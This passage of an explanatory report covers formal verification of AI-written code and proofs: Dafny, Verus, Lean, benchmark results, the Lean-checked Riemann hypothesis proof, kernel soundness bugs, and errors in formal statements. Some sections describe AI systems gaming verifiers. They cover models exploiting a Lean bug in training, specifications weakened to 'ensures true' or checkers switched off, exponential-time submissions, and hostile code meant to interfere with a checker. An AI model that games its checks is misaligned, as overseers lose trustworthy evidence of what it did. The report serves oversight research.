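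Approximation also produces false alarms. If the clinic's program reads the first patient from a list that another part of the program always fills, an analyser that does not track the connection will warn that the list may be empty. Some analysers are designed to miss certain errors in order to reduce such warnings, and none can be exact for every program. Programmers write little or nothing extra to use an analyser, but they have to sort real problems from false ones. Most analysers check for general faults, such as division by zero or reading past the end of a list. They would not report that a patient is missing from the clinic's list, because they have no information about which patients belong in it.

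### Turning a program into formulas

Solver-backed verifiers check a program against its own specification on every input. Dafny is a programming language with specifications built in, and Verus adds them to Rust, a language for fast, low-level software. Both translate code and specification into logical formulas and pass these to a solver, the kind of software that Logic-LM used for puzzles. In Dafny, the sorting program looks like this:

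```dafny
predicate Ordered(s: seq<int>) {
  forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |s| ==> s[i] <= s[j]
}

method Insert(s: seq<int>, x: int) returns (r: seq<int>)
  requires Ordered(s)
  ensures Ordered(r)
  ensures multiset(r) == multiset(s) + multiset{x}

method Sort(items: seq<int>) returns (result: seq<int>)
  ensures Ordered(result)
  ensures multiset(result) == multiset(items)
{
  result := [];
  var n := 0;
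  while n < |items|
    invariant 0 <= n <= |items|
    invariant Ordered(result)
    invariant multiset(result) == multiset(items[..n])
  {
    assert items[..n+1] == items[..n] + [items[n]];
    result := Insert(result, items[n]);
    n := n + 1;
  }
  assert items[..n] == items;
}
```

A `requires` line gives a condition that must hold when a method starts, and an `ensures` line gives one that must hold when it ends. A multiset is a collection that records how many times each element appears. The listing omits the body of `Insert`, which has its own loop. The two `assert` lines point the solver to useful facts about parts of the list.

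The loop in `Sort` can run any number of times, so the verifier cannot check each round separately. Instead, the programmer supplies a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first round and after every round. Here the invariant is that after *n* rounds, the result is in order and contains exactly the first *n* ages.

Write *O*(*r*) for "*r* is in order" and *M*(*r*) for the multiset of items in *r*. Let *r* be the result before a round and *r*′ the list that `Insert` returns. Dafny has to prove three main formulas about the loop:

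- Start: *O*([ ]) and *M*([ ]) = *M*(`items[..0]`).
- Round: if *n* < |`items`|, *O*(*r*), *M*(*r*) = *M*(`items[..n]`), *O*(*r*′) and *M*(*r*′) = *M*(*r*) + {`items[n]`}, then *O*(*r*′) and *M*(*r*′) = *M*(`items[..n+1]`).
- End: if *n* = |`items`|, *O*(*r*) and *M*(*r*) = *M*(`items[..n]`), then *O*(*r*) and *M*(*r*) = *M*(`items`).

For each formula, the solver searches for values that would make it false. If it proves that none exist, the formula holds for every list of any length. Dafny also confirms that the loop ends, since the number of ages left to insert falls by one in each round. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) works through the same three obligations for a loop that adds the numbers from 1 to *n*, whose invariant is that the sum so far equals *i*(*i* + 1)/2.

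Dafny checks the body of `Insert` separately, and the faulty version fails this check. When *x* is already in the list, the faulty code returns *s* unchanged, so the solver would have to prove that *M*(*s*) = *M*(*s*) + {*x*}. For *s* = [52] and *x* = 52, this would mean that a collection with one 52 equals a collection with two. Dafny therefore rejects the program, even though nobody thought to test equal ages.

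A verified program can still be useless if the specification omits something that matters. The sorting specification does not mention running time, so a program could satisfy it by trying every possible order until it found the right one. 20 patients can be ordered in about 2.4 quintillion ways. *P³* (2026) reports that models sometimes submit exponential-time programs to benchmarks that set no limit on running time.

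The main burden is writing the extra text that guides the solver. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,006 verified Rust programs for competitive-programming problems. The median program had 33 lines of code, 26 lines of specification and 94 lines of proof, including 12 loop invariants. Rejection by a verifier does not show that a program is wrong, because a correct program can also fail if its invariants are too weak or the solver runs out of time.

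### Proof assistants

In a proof assistant, the author constructs the whole argument. The correctness of the sorting function becomes a theorem in Lean:

```lean
theorem sort_correct (items : List Int) :
    (sort items).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (sort items).Perm items
```

The first half means that no item is larger than any later one, and the second means that the output is a permutation, or rearrangement, of the input. Lean programmers would normally define `sort` recursively, to sort everything after the first item and then insert that item. The proof follows the same structure. The theorem holds for an empty list. If it holds for everything after the first item, it also holds for the whole list, because `insert` preserves the order and adds exactly one item.

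The author writes this argument using tactics, which are commands that carry out standard proof steps. Lean turns the tactics into a complete proof, which the kernel checks. Lean can express almost any mathematical claim, including many that automatic solvers cannot prove. As with Dafny, a proof covers every input but guarantees only what the theorem states.

Proofs about real software are harder because they have to account for details of the machine. Ganguly and colleagues translated Rust programs into Lean in a form that makes every possible failure explicit. In such a translation of `insert`, the addition in `i = i + 1` could exceed the largest number the computer can store, and reading `s[i]` could go past the end of the list. The proof has to show that neither happens, even though these limits have nothing to do with the mathematical idea of sorting.

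### Checking a proof and finding one

A proof can be far easier to check than to find because the checker never has to choose the next step. Suppose a proof has 20 steps, with ten plausible moves at each. A blind search could have to try 10<sup>20</sup> sequences, but a checker given the proof only has to confirm 20 steps.

In practice, finding a proof can take far more computation than checking it. Ganguly and colleagues' system used more than 300 subagents, copies of the model working on separate parts of the problem, for its hardest proofs. In one example, the system tried several tactics at once and generated about 30,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), but the tactic that worked was about 30 tokens long. Lean takes about 0.2 seconds to process a submission once it has loaded its libraries.

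The advantage is smaller for tools like Dafny. A Dafny file contains invariants and hints but not the solver's full reasoning, so each check repeats the solver's search. Even a short Lean proof can require a long calculation to check.

In 1997, George Necula used this difference between finding and checking to let a computer run programs from authors it had no reason to trust. His method, proof-carrying code, has four steps:

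1. The owner of the computer publishes a safety policy, such as which parts of memory a program may use.
2. The author sends a program together with a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The owner's software works out, from the program itself, the formula that must be true for the program to be safe.
4. It checks that the proof establishes this formula, and only then runs the program.

The owner does not need to know who the author is or how the author found the proof. If somebody alters the program on the way, step 3 may produce a different formula that the proof no longer fits, and the computer rejects the program. If the proof still fits, the altered program is also safe. Necula applied the method to packet filters, small programs that select network traffic inside an operating system, where a fault could bring down the whole machine.

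An AI model can serve as the untrusted author, as long as it cannot choose what it has to prove. Ganguly and colleagues fix the theorem before the model starts. A separate program then rechecks the finished file for gaps and unapproved assumptions, and does not rely on the model's report of success. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) screened models' answers for commands that switch off the checker and for specifications rewritten as `ensures true`, which any program satisfies.

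Necula's policies were also easier to supply than full specifications. One rule about memory can cover every program a computer receives, but a sorting program and a billing program each need their own statement of what counts as correct.

### How well models write verified code

Verified code consists of a specification, a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. Benchmarks differ in which of these they supply and who wrote the specifications. *Verina* (2025) introduced 189 hand-curated tasks in Lean, on which OpenAI's o3 model at first had an end-to-end proof rate of 4.9 percent. An older Lean benchmark, CLEVER, also asks the model to write its own specification and prove it equivalent to a human-written reference. Sosso, Arora and Spitters reran CLEVER with newer agents in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) and found 80 of its 161 reference specifications arguably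 wrong. The CLEVER team accepted all 80 findings.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Who wrote the specifications | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vericoding (2025) | 12,504 in Dafny, Verus and Lean | People and models, with many translated by models | Best single model: 67.5% in Dafny, 30.9% in Verus, 17.9% in Lean |
| CLEVER | 161 in Lean | People | Up to 59 tasks completed end to end in 2026, compared with 1 originally |
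| VeriContest | 1,006 in Verus | People wrote 91; an agent drafted the rest and experts reviewed them | GPT-5.5, one attempt: 13.8% of proofs, 6.8% end to end |
| VERINA | 189 in Lean | Curated by hand | Fable 5 resolved all 189 |
| NTP4VC | 600 in Lean | Taken from existing verification projects | Fable 5 proved 588 and refuted 9 |
| AEGIS | 2,000 sampled, in Lean | A model | Fable 5 proved 52.7% |

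Ganguly and colleagues published the last three results in October 2026. They used Anthropic's Fable 5 with no extra training. "Resolved" means the system proved either the statement or its negation. A refutation is also useful to an overseer, because it shows the claim about the program is false. Results on VERINA rose from 4.9 percent to every task in less than a year and a half, although the newer system used far more computation and its count includes refutations.

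Bursuc and colleagues report higher headline rates than those in the table, at 82 percent for Dafny, 44 percent for Verus and 27 percent for Lean. In these rates, a task counts as solved if any of nine models solved it. The researchers ran these experiments on the roughly 2,000 to 2,400 tasks per language that remained after quality checks and the removal of one large Lean collection.

The languages in that benchmark had different sets of tasks, so the success rates can't be used to compare the tools directly. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same 77 classical algorithms in all three. Gemini-3 Flash solved 40.3 percent in Dafny, while success was 24.7 percent in Verus and 7.8 percent in Lean. Dafny's solver automates more of the proof, and its integers have no upper limit. Verus also requires proofs about memory and machine arithmetic, and Lean requires the proof to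 be written out explicitly. By October, Ganguly and colleagues' system had resolved all 77 tasks in Lean.

Results also depend heavily on how many chances a model gets. In Xie and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 wrote correct Rust code for 97.5 percent of the problems. Given a correct program and its specification, it found an acceptable proof on the first attempt only 13.8 percent of the time. On a sample of 200 problems, it proved 48.5 percent after ten rounds of reading Verus's error messages and revising, compared with 20.5 percent after ten independent attempts. Smaller or older models do much worse. *Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?* (2026) gave six open-weight models one attempt at each of 100 theorems in Coq, the proof assistant now called Rocq. The best model proved 12, and three proved none.

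AEGIS is a harder test of Fable 5 because its code is closer to ordinary software. Ganguly and colleagues had a model write Rust solutions to programming problems, translated the solutions into Lean, and had an agent write claims about them. Given up to 30 minutes per claim, the system proved 84.1 percent of the claims about edge cases but only 31.0 percent of those that stated a program's explicit contract. An overseer who wants a full account of what a program does therefore still often gets no verdict.

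Ma and colleagues' 500 software problems are closer still to everyday work. An agent that could see the developers' fix wrote each specification. With these specifications, Claude Opus 4.8's fixes passed the hidden tests in 94.0 to 96.2 percent of cases, depending on the verifier, compared with 85.0 percent without them. Almost all of the fixes made with these specifications also came with a proof. When Claude wrote its own specifications, it did no better than without any, mostly because they left out part of the required behaviour.

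These proofs cover only a model of the changed code, not the whole Python project, and they rely on assumptions about the existing functions that the code calls. Ma and colleagues tested those assumptions with generated inputs and used language models to judge whether the Python fix matched the verified version. The guarantee for the Python fix is therefore weaker than the proof.

### Training models against a verifier

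A verifier can also provide the reward in reinforcement learning, as fixed rules did when Senatorov and colleagues trained models to write graphs. Tan tried using Dafny's verifier this way in a May 2026 MIT thesis.

In the first experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters raised its average reward on held-out tasks from 0.022 to 0.581. The reward included partial credit for code that compiled but failed verification. Tan then inspected a sample of the outputs and found that many specifications were so weak that trivial programs satisfied them. Of the 2,334 tasks, 1,149 remained after filtering out those that had weak specifications, gave away the answer or were very easy. A new run on the remaining tasks peaked at 0.247 and then fell to 0.097.

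For the next experiment, Tan used a model with 30 billion parameters and allowed up to four attempts per task, with Dafny's error messages after each failure. The scoring was strict about cheating:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Verified on attempt *t* | 0.75<sup>*t* − 1</sup> |
| Compiles but fails verification | 0.1 |
| Does not compile | 0 |
| Cannot be read in the required format | −0.1 |
| Changes the specification or bypasses the verifier | −0.5 |

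Training raised the share of held-out tasks verified within four attempts from 5.4 to 31.1 percent. The thesis abstract mistakenly gives the starting figure as 9.7 percent, which is the smaller model's final result.

The model learned to write better first drafts but learned little about repairing them. Of 90 logged successes on held-out tasks, 87 came on the first attempt. In the training logs, about half of the episodes that began with a failure ended in empty or nearly empty edits. GPT-5.5, by contrast, made most of its gains on Xie and colleagues' problems by revising.

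Tan also explains why verifier rewards are hard to learn from when tasks are difficult. This kind of training compares answers to the same task, so it learns nothing if they all succeed or all fail. If each answer passes with probability *p*, the chance that a group of *K* answers contains both successes and failures is

1 − *p*<sup>*K*</sup> − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>

At a success rate of 5 percent, fewer than one in five groups of four answers contain both a success and a failure, compared with seven in eight at a success rate of 50 percent. Partial credit for code that compiles gives the model more to learn from, but it also rewards programs that Dafny has not verified.

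## How far a proof checker can be trusted

Lean checks proofs and Dafny checks programs, but both are software with bugs, so their results can be wrong. In July 2026, Lean accepted a false disproof of a famous conjecture. Four months later, mathematicians relied on Lean to accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody had read from start to finish.

### The kernel and the trusted base

Most of a proof assistant can have bugs without causing it to accept an invalid proof. Lean's tactics pass the kernel a proof term, a complete record of the logical steps. A faulty tactic may waste time or build a bad term, but the kernel should reject that term. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a teaching text, describes the same division of work, in which tactics propose proofs and the kernel decides whether to accept them.

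People who receive a proof from an untrusted author therefore have to examine the kernel, but not the author or the search. A small kernel is easier to read and has fewer places for a mistake. Since a proof term is ordinary data, anyone can also save it to a file and pass it to a second kernel, written by other people in another programming language. Logicians call this possibility the De Bruijn criterion, after the Dutch mathematician who designed one of the first computer systems for checking proofs.

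The trusted base includes more than the kernel. For `sort_correct`, the theorem about the clinic's list of ages, it also includes the compiler that turned the kernel's source code into a working program, the computer that runs it, the axioms (statements Lean accepts without proof), and the wording of the theorem. If the clinic then runs the sorting program on real patients' ages, it also relies on Lean's compiler and runtime. The proof does not cover the runtime, which is the support code that manages memory and basic operations while a program runs.

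Untrusted authors create another difficulty, because a Lean file can run its own code while Lean compiles it. Mathematicians use this feature, called metaprogramming, to write new tactics, but a hostile author could use it to interfere with the check. A careful overseer therefore compiles the file in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the computer, and checks an exported copy of the proof elsewhere.

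### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function ζ(*s*), whose zeros are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. It consisted of 175,187 Lean files, about 17 million lines, and came with no readable paper. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof were correct.

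The certificate follows four questions that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published on 12 November in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the theorem as stated? Does it depend on a bug in Lean's kernel?

The first was unusually easy to answer here. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. In ordinary notation, it reads:

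> For every complex number *s*, if ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, and *s* ≠ 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2.

Some theorems need thousands of lines of new definitions before anyone can state them, and a mistake in those definitions would change what the proof establishes.

Code at this scale is hard to compile. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine quickly ran out of memory. He told the company that he could not make any claims about the work until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. For the Riemann proof, dozens of people reported that the library compiled, and all got the same exported proof file. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also compared the proof's copy of Mathlib with the official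 one and found them identical, byte for byte, so nobody had altered the library's definitions.

To confirm that the code proved the right theorem, volunteers wrote a short "challenge" file that imports only Mathlib and states the hypothesis with its proof left blank. A program called comparator then checked that the theorem in Alpöge's library was the same as the one in the challenge. A second tool, con-leche, made the comparison independently and got the same result. Sutherland also listed the axioms behind the five main theorems, which include a generalisation of the hypothesis to a wider family of functions. Only Lean's three standard axioms appeared. A gap in the proof would have added another axiom to the list.

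For the last question, several kernels checked the exported proof, a file of more than 61 gigabytes. The export is inert, so any hostile code in the original files could not reach the checkers. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, had introduced two of these kernels only five weeks earlier in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026).

| Checker | Origin | Result for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|
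| Official kernel | Lean's own, in C++ | Accepted all 175,187 files |
| nanoda | Written separately in Rust by Chris Bailey | Accepted the export after 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| lean4lean | Written in Lean by Mario Carneiro, closely following the official kernel | Accepted all files, five of them only after Sutherland raised a step limit |
| con-leche | Written in Lean, with a proof that it is consistent | Accepted the export in just over 3 minutes on 64 threads |
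| con-ron | Translation of con-leche into Rust | Among the checkers that the certificate lists as having accepted the proof |

The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean at the time did not support one kind of definition in the file, so they gave no verdict, which is different from rejecting the proof. Sutherland later got a verdict from con-leche by using a newer version.

Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the main checks from Alpöge's published archive. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all of them finished without errors on 21 November.

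None of these checks explains why the hypothesis is true. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge released only code because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but does not yet prove any of them outright. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, cut the Lean proof to about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of its original length. All six kernels in Rubinstein's run accepted the short version a day later. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years.

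A written proof of the same hypothesis appeared on the day of Alpöge's release. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, which the mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading for months. About eight hours later, according to Torres, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found in it with the help of AI models. Language models can evidently search a very long written argument quickly. But if the models had found nothing, mathematicians would still have needed to read all 940 pages before accepting the result, whereas they accepted Alpöge's within a day.

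### Faults in the checkers

Proof assistants have also accepted invalid proofs. An early case involving AI was DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025. DeepSeek trained the model to write Lean proofs through reinforcement learning, rewarding it when Lean accepted a proof. But the older version of Lean that DeepSeek was using had a bug that made it accept some outputs that were not proofs. Training against a checker can teach a model to depend on a bug that nobody knows about, so the model's use of this one need not have resulted from a deliberate search.

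By 2026, people were using AI to look for such faults. Early that year, Tristan Stérin found seven bugs in Rocq with Claude's help. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that for many years users found very few bugs that affected the soundness of Lean's proofs, but that models then became very good at finding them. He reports a short spike in the summer of 2026 in the number of such bugs found in Lean's kernel, its other checkers and rival proof assistants.

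On 22 July the Lean team fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker could have used the bug to prove any statement, true or false (Lean 4.32.1 release notes, 2026). The attack required hostile code to run in the same process as the kernel. Comparator keeps the two apart, so its users were safe.

The next bug was worse. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean disproof, produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. The disproof had no visible gaps, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda accepted it. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows, and reported the bug. De Moura (2026) writes in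 *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the Lean team pushed a fix one hour later.

This time the fault was in the kernel itself, which left out a check when it handled one complicated kind of definition. Comparator offered no protection, according to Lean's notes on version 4.32.2 (2026). De Moura calls the fault a programming mistake, not a hole in Lean's logic. Ordinary proofs would not have triggered it, because the part of Lean that reads normal code catches the error before it reaches the kernel. That should reassure a mathematician trying to write a valid proof, but it is less reassuring to someone who has to judge an AI system's work, since nothing confines the system to ordinary code.

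A fault outside the kernel can be just as damaging. In September the security company Trail of Bits showed Lean displaying a tiny "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem as correct. The fault was in Lean's runtime, and Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports that it affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. Alpöge's proof was built for version 4.33.1, but the verdict on it does not depend on the faulty runtime, because nanoda is written in Rust and Sutherland built his copy of con-leche with a later version of Lean.

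### A verified program with two bugs

These faults concern how Lean checks proofs, but things can also go wrong when people run a program that Lean has verified, as lean-zip shows. In early 2026, ten AI agents wrote a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved it correct. In *Lean*, a March talk, de Moura (2026) summed up the achievement as "Not tested. Proved." One of the main theorems is that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original.

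*who watches the watchers* (2026), Gopinathan's April post, describes fuzzing the code, which means running it on huge numbers of random or damaged inputs to see whether it fails. With Claude's help, Gopinathan ran the code 105 million times. The verified code produced no memory errors, a remarkable result for software that handles damaged files.

The experiment still turned up two bugs. One was in a part of the program that had no specification, and it let a damaged file halt the program. The other was in Lean's runtime, which wrote past the end of a block of memory. Attackers can sometimes use such errors to take control of a program. Because the fault was in the runtime, it also put other Lean programs at risk, verified or not. Gopinathan submitted a fix.

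Both bugs were outside what the agents had proved, so they did not invalidate the proofs. But "proved correct" had suggested a wider guarantee. An overseer who is told that a program is "proved correct" needs to know which parts of the running system the theorem covers, and the theorem does not list the parts it leaves out.

### What repeated checking can repair

Openness helps people find and repair such faults, as defenders of proof assistants can point out, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice them soon. Anyone can inspect the kernel, report a bug and write a competing checker. After a repair, anyone can rerun old proofs to find out which ones relied on the fault. The Collatz case supports much of the defenders' argument. An outsider found the bug three days after Kumar published the disproof, and the repair took an hour. But the runtime fault that Trail of Bits found had been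 present in every stable version of Lean.

The second checker also failed, which is the harder problem. An invalid proof gets past both checkers only if both kernels accept it. If each kernel wrongly accepted one invalid proof in 10,000, and the errors were unrelated, both would accept only one in 100 million. This reasoning works for accidental mistakes, but not for an author who searches for an invalid proof that both kernels accept, because the author needs only one, however rare such proofs are.

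Kumar's disproof was of this second kind. It combined the kernel bug with an unrelated bug in nanoda. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and Bailey's project had fixed it about a week before the kernel bug became known, so people who had updated nanoda were protected. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. De Moura concludes that independent checking still works, since the false proof needed a different bug in each program, but that users must keep both programs up to date.

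Lawrence Paulson, the original developer of the proof assistant Isabelle, drew the opposite lesson in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). He says he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a kernel had let through. He compares using one to towing a spare car everywhere and finding, after a breakdown, that the spare does not work either. In his view, Lean's kernel does too much. Isabelle and its relatives derive recursive functions and data types from a few simple principles, outside the kernel, where a mistake cannot make the logic contradictory. This requires a lot of tedious work from the people who build the system.

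Two days after Paulson's post, de Moura published some opposing evidence. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had searched Lean's kernel with an AI system specialised in security and found several more bugs, all of which Nanoda caught. Selsam found these bugs by looking for them, not in a proof that anyone had relied on, so they do not fully answer Paulson. They do show that a second checker can reject proofs that the first would wrongly accept. But a second checker can share the first's bugs if it copies the first's design. Lean4lean had the same Collatz bug as the official kernel because Carneiro had carried over the official design for that part.

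Another approach is to prove that the checker is correct. Carneiro began this work with lean4lean, which he wrote in Lean so that people could prove facts about the checker itself, as he explains in *Lean4Lean*. The proof did not yet cover the part with the Collatz bug, and de Moura expects that finishing the proof would have exposed the bug. The correctness proof for another checker, con-leche, was finished first. Claude wrote both con-leche and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that all of it can be interpreted as true statements about sets. If set theory is consistent, con-leche therefore cannot accept a contradiction. The extra assurance does not slow checking, since con-leche executes about 30 percent fewer instructions than the official kernel when it checks Mathlib.

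Even this guarantee depends on other software being correct. Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so a fault in the kernel could in principle have let a mistake through. Con-leche also relies on Lean's compiler and runtime, where Gopinathan and Trail of Bits both found bugs. For this reason, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same procedure. A bad proof would now have to get past both versions, and de Moura thinks the Lean and Rust compilers are very unlikely to share a fault.

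In the Riemann verification, Claude helped to find the proof, wrote con-leche and ran the commands for both Sutherland's and Rubinstein's checks. Someone who worried that Claude might favour its own work could download the exported file and run nanoda themselves, as others did. No comparable check is available when one language model approves another's written argument, because running the judging model again only produces another opinion.

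People who know Lean well disagree about whether AI systems will start to exploit such bugs unprompted. Breitner has seen no agent try it without explicit instructions, only publicity stunts made to look that way. In a public wager, *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, one side bets that within a year a flawed AI proof will pass comparator and fool experts for at least 48 hours. That side argues that companies have strong financial reasons to train models on theorem proving, and that reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 gives this argument some support, since its training had already rewarded outputs that passed because of a bug.

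An overseer's protection also depends on which checks people run. The documentation for comparator on Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists what its users still have to trust, including the sandbox and the kernel. If they turn on nanoda, a second kernel, only one of the two has to be correct. Since October, a single command has run a proof through the official kernel and four others. The Riemann proof got this much attention because it was famous. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45 percent of them with Lean code. By 12 November nobody had systematically run Buzzard's tests on that code, though he had no reason to think it would fail them. Three of the papers, all without Lean code, had been retracted by then over a sign error.

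The size of the proofs is also becoming a problem. One Lean project already exceeds 50 million lines, and de Moura reports proposals for libraries of more than a billion. External checkers currently need the whole proof exported and rechecked each time, which he says will not work at that scale. The Lean team is developing more compact files and checkers that process only what has changed. Until those exist, the largest AI-written proofs will be the hardest to check independently.

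## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

Mathematicians could accept the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day partly because experts had agreed on the formal statement long before anyone proved it. Most formal statements have no such history. Somebody translates a question into code, and a mechanical check confirms an answer to the translated question. The third premise of the case for programs is that the translated question is the one people wanted answered. But translators often get the question wrong, even when nobody is trying to cheat.

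Experts find this work slow. Tan gives the example of the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to check a difficult modern theorem in Lean. A team of mathematicians needed a month just to state its key intermediate theorem.

### Small examples of the main faults

A model can misread a sentence and then calculate flawlessly. The clinic used half of its *remaining* doses on Tuesday, but suppose the model takes half of the original 48:

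```python
doses = 48
used_monday = doses // 3
used_tuesday = doses // 2
doses_left = doses - used_monday - used_tuesday
print(doses_left)
```

The program runs perfectly and prints 8, although the right answer is 16. Lean accepts the matching theorem too:

```lean
example : 48 - 48 / 3 - 48 / 2 = 8 := rfl
```

The theorem is true, so every sound kernel will accept it. An overseer can find the mistake only by comparing the theorem with the original question. A written chain of reasoning can contain the same misreading, but it doesn't come with a formal verdict of "correct", which a hurried overseer might take as confirmation that the question was also read correctly.

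The conventions of a formal language can also change a statement's meaning. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtraction stops at zero. If the clinic has 48 doses and promises 20 and then another 30, Lean can prove that 48 − 20 − 30 = 0, which hides a shortage of two. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a problem in which *t*² − 12*t* + 180 should equal 160 when *t* is 2. The translator used natural numbers, so 4 − 24 became 0 and the expression came to 180, which made the formal theorem false although the original was true.

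An incomplete specification is right as far as it goes but leaves out something that people wanted. If the clinic's sorting specification loses its rearrangement condition, Dafny verifies a program that discards every patient:

```dafny
method Sort(items: seq<int>) returns (result: seq<int>)
  ensures Ordered(result)
{
  result := [];
}
```

Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a similar gap in a textbook exercise in group theory. The exercise asks for a proof that a certain subgroup exists for some prime *p*. The Lean version left out the requirement that *p* be prime, so *p* = 1 satisfies it trivially.

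A theorem can also be true for an empty reason, because contradictory assumptions imply everything:

```lean
example (doses used : Nat) (h₁ : doses = 48) (h₂ : used ≤ doses)
    (h₃ : used = 50) : doses - used = 1000 := by omega
```

Each assumption looks reasonable, but they cannot all be true, which makes the theorem vacuous. The arithmetic tactic `omega` derives a contradiction from them, and Lean accepts the proof that 1,000 doses are left.

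The same thing happened in CombiBench, a set of 100 problems about counting and arrangement. One problem concerns an endless sequence of letters whose shortest repeating block has length *N*. The translator expressed "shortest" by assuming that no number smaller than *N* is a period. But 0 counts as a period in Lean, because shifting a sequence by zero places leaves it unchanged, so the assumptions contradict each other. A model proved the theorem from that contradiction without doing any of the intended mathematics. The maintainers have since corrected the formal statement.

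### How often translators make mistakes

The best evidence comes from benchmarks, which pair informal problems with formal statements. One of the most widely used, miniF2F, has 488 problems, many from mathematics competitions. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) found mismatches between the informal and formal versions of more than half of the problems, and corrected over 300 Lean statements. Sixteen were impossible to prove as written, because of slips such as a missing bracket. In 81 cases, the formal goal was much easier than the informal problem.

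These faults distorted test scores in both directions. After the researchers restored 36 of the oversimplified problems, one prover's successes on them fell from 26 to 7. A stronger prover solved 8 of 13 problems that had been impossible before the repair.

Translation errors also weakened whole systems. At the time, the best translator had a published score of about 97 percent and a leading prover about 71 percent. If those scores had held when the two were combined, the pair would have solved about 69 percent of the problems from their English wording, but Ospanov and colleagues measured about 35 percent.

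Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched more widely by running automatic checkers on 13 versions of five benchmarks, which produced 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases the checkers also produced a certificate that a machine can check, such as a counterexample. The versions overlap, so one fault may count several times. About half of the certified cases also appear to be unproved axioms in a single benchmark. The rate is clearer for FormalMath, which has 141 certified faults in 5,560 problems, or about one for every 40.

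That rate is a minimum, because the software cannot detect a missing condition if the remaining statement is true and not vacuous. In two Lean copies of miniF2F, it certified only 6 and 13 faults, far fewer than Ospanov and colleagues found by reading. But it also certified eight faults in each of the two versions they had repaired, so their careful reading had missed some too.

Experts can make mistakes in formal statements even when they review them carefully. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months translating the main results of 50 papers from this leading journal into Lean by hand and reviewing each translation in depth. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then found mistakes in 11 of the 50 translations. In seven other cases, the published paper had left out a condition that the theorem needs.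 One paper, for example, stated that a positive quantity is at most a multiple of a logarithm, without excluding a case in which the logarithm is zero. Human readers fill in such conditions without noticing, but Lean checks the statement exactly as written.

Machine translators can do worse at preserving a problem's meaning. *From 67% to 97%* (igorrivin, 2026) reports a test of Aristotle, Harmonic's prover, on 823 problems from a classic analysis text. Aristotle produced complete proofs for 97.6 percent of the problems, but only 67.3 percent of its formal statements had the right meaning.

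Mistakes spread when a whole theory depends on them. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents translate a logic textbook into about 85,000 lines of Lean. Human experts spent about six person-months on corrections and rewrote roughly 30 percent of the major definitions, implicit assumptions and core theorems.

One agent misstated the rule for proving that something is true of everything. A logician may prove a claim about an arbitrary patient and conclude that it holds for all patients, as long as no assumption singles that patient out. The agent omitted this restriction, which came at the end of a long definition. Without it, the assumption that one patient is 70 would prove that every patient is 70. Lean accepted the faulty rule because it was a well-formed definition. The agent then repeatedly failed to prove a later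 theorem and had no way to tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong.

### Erdős problem 124

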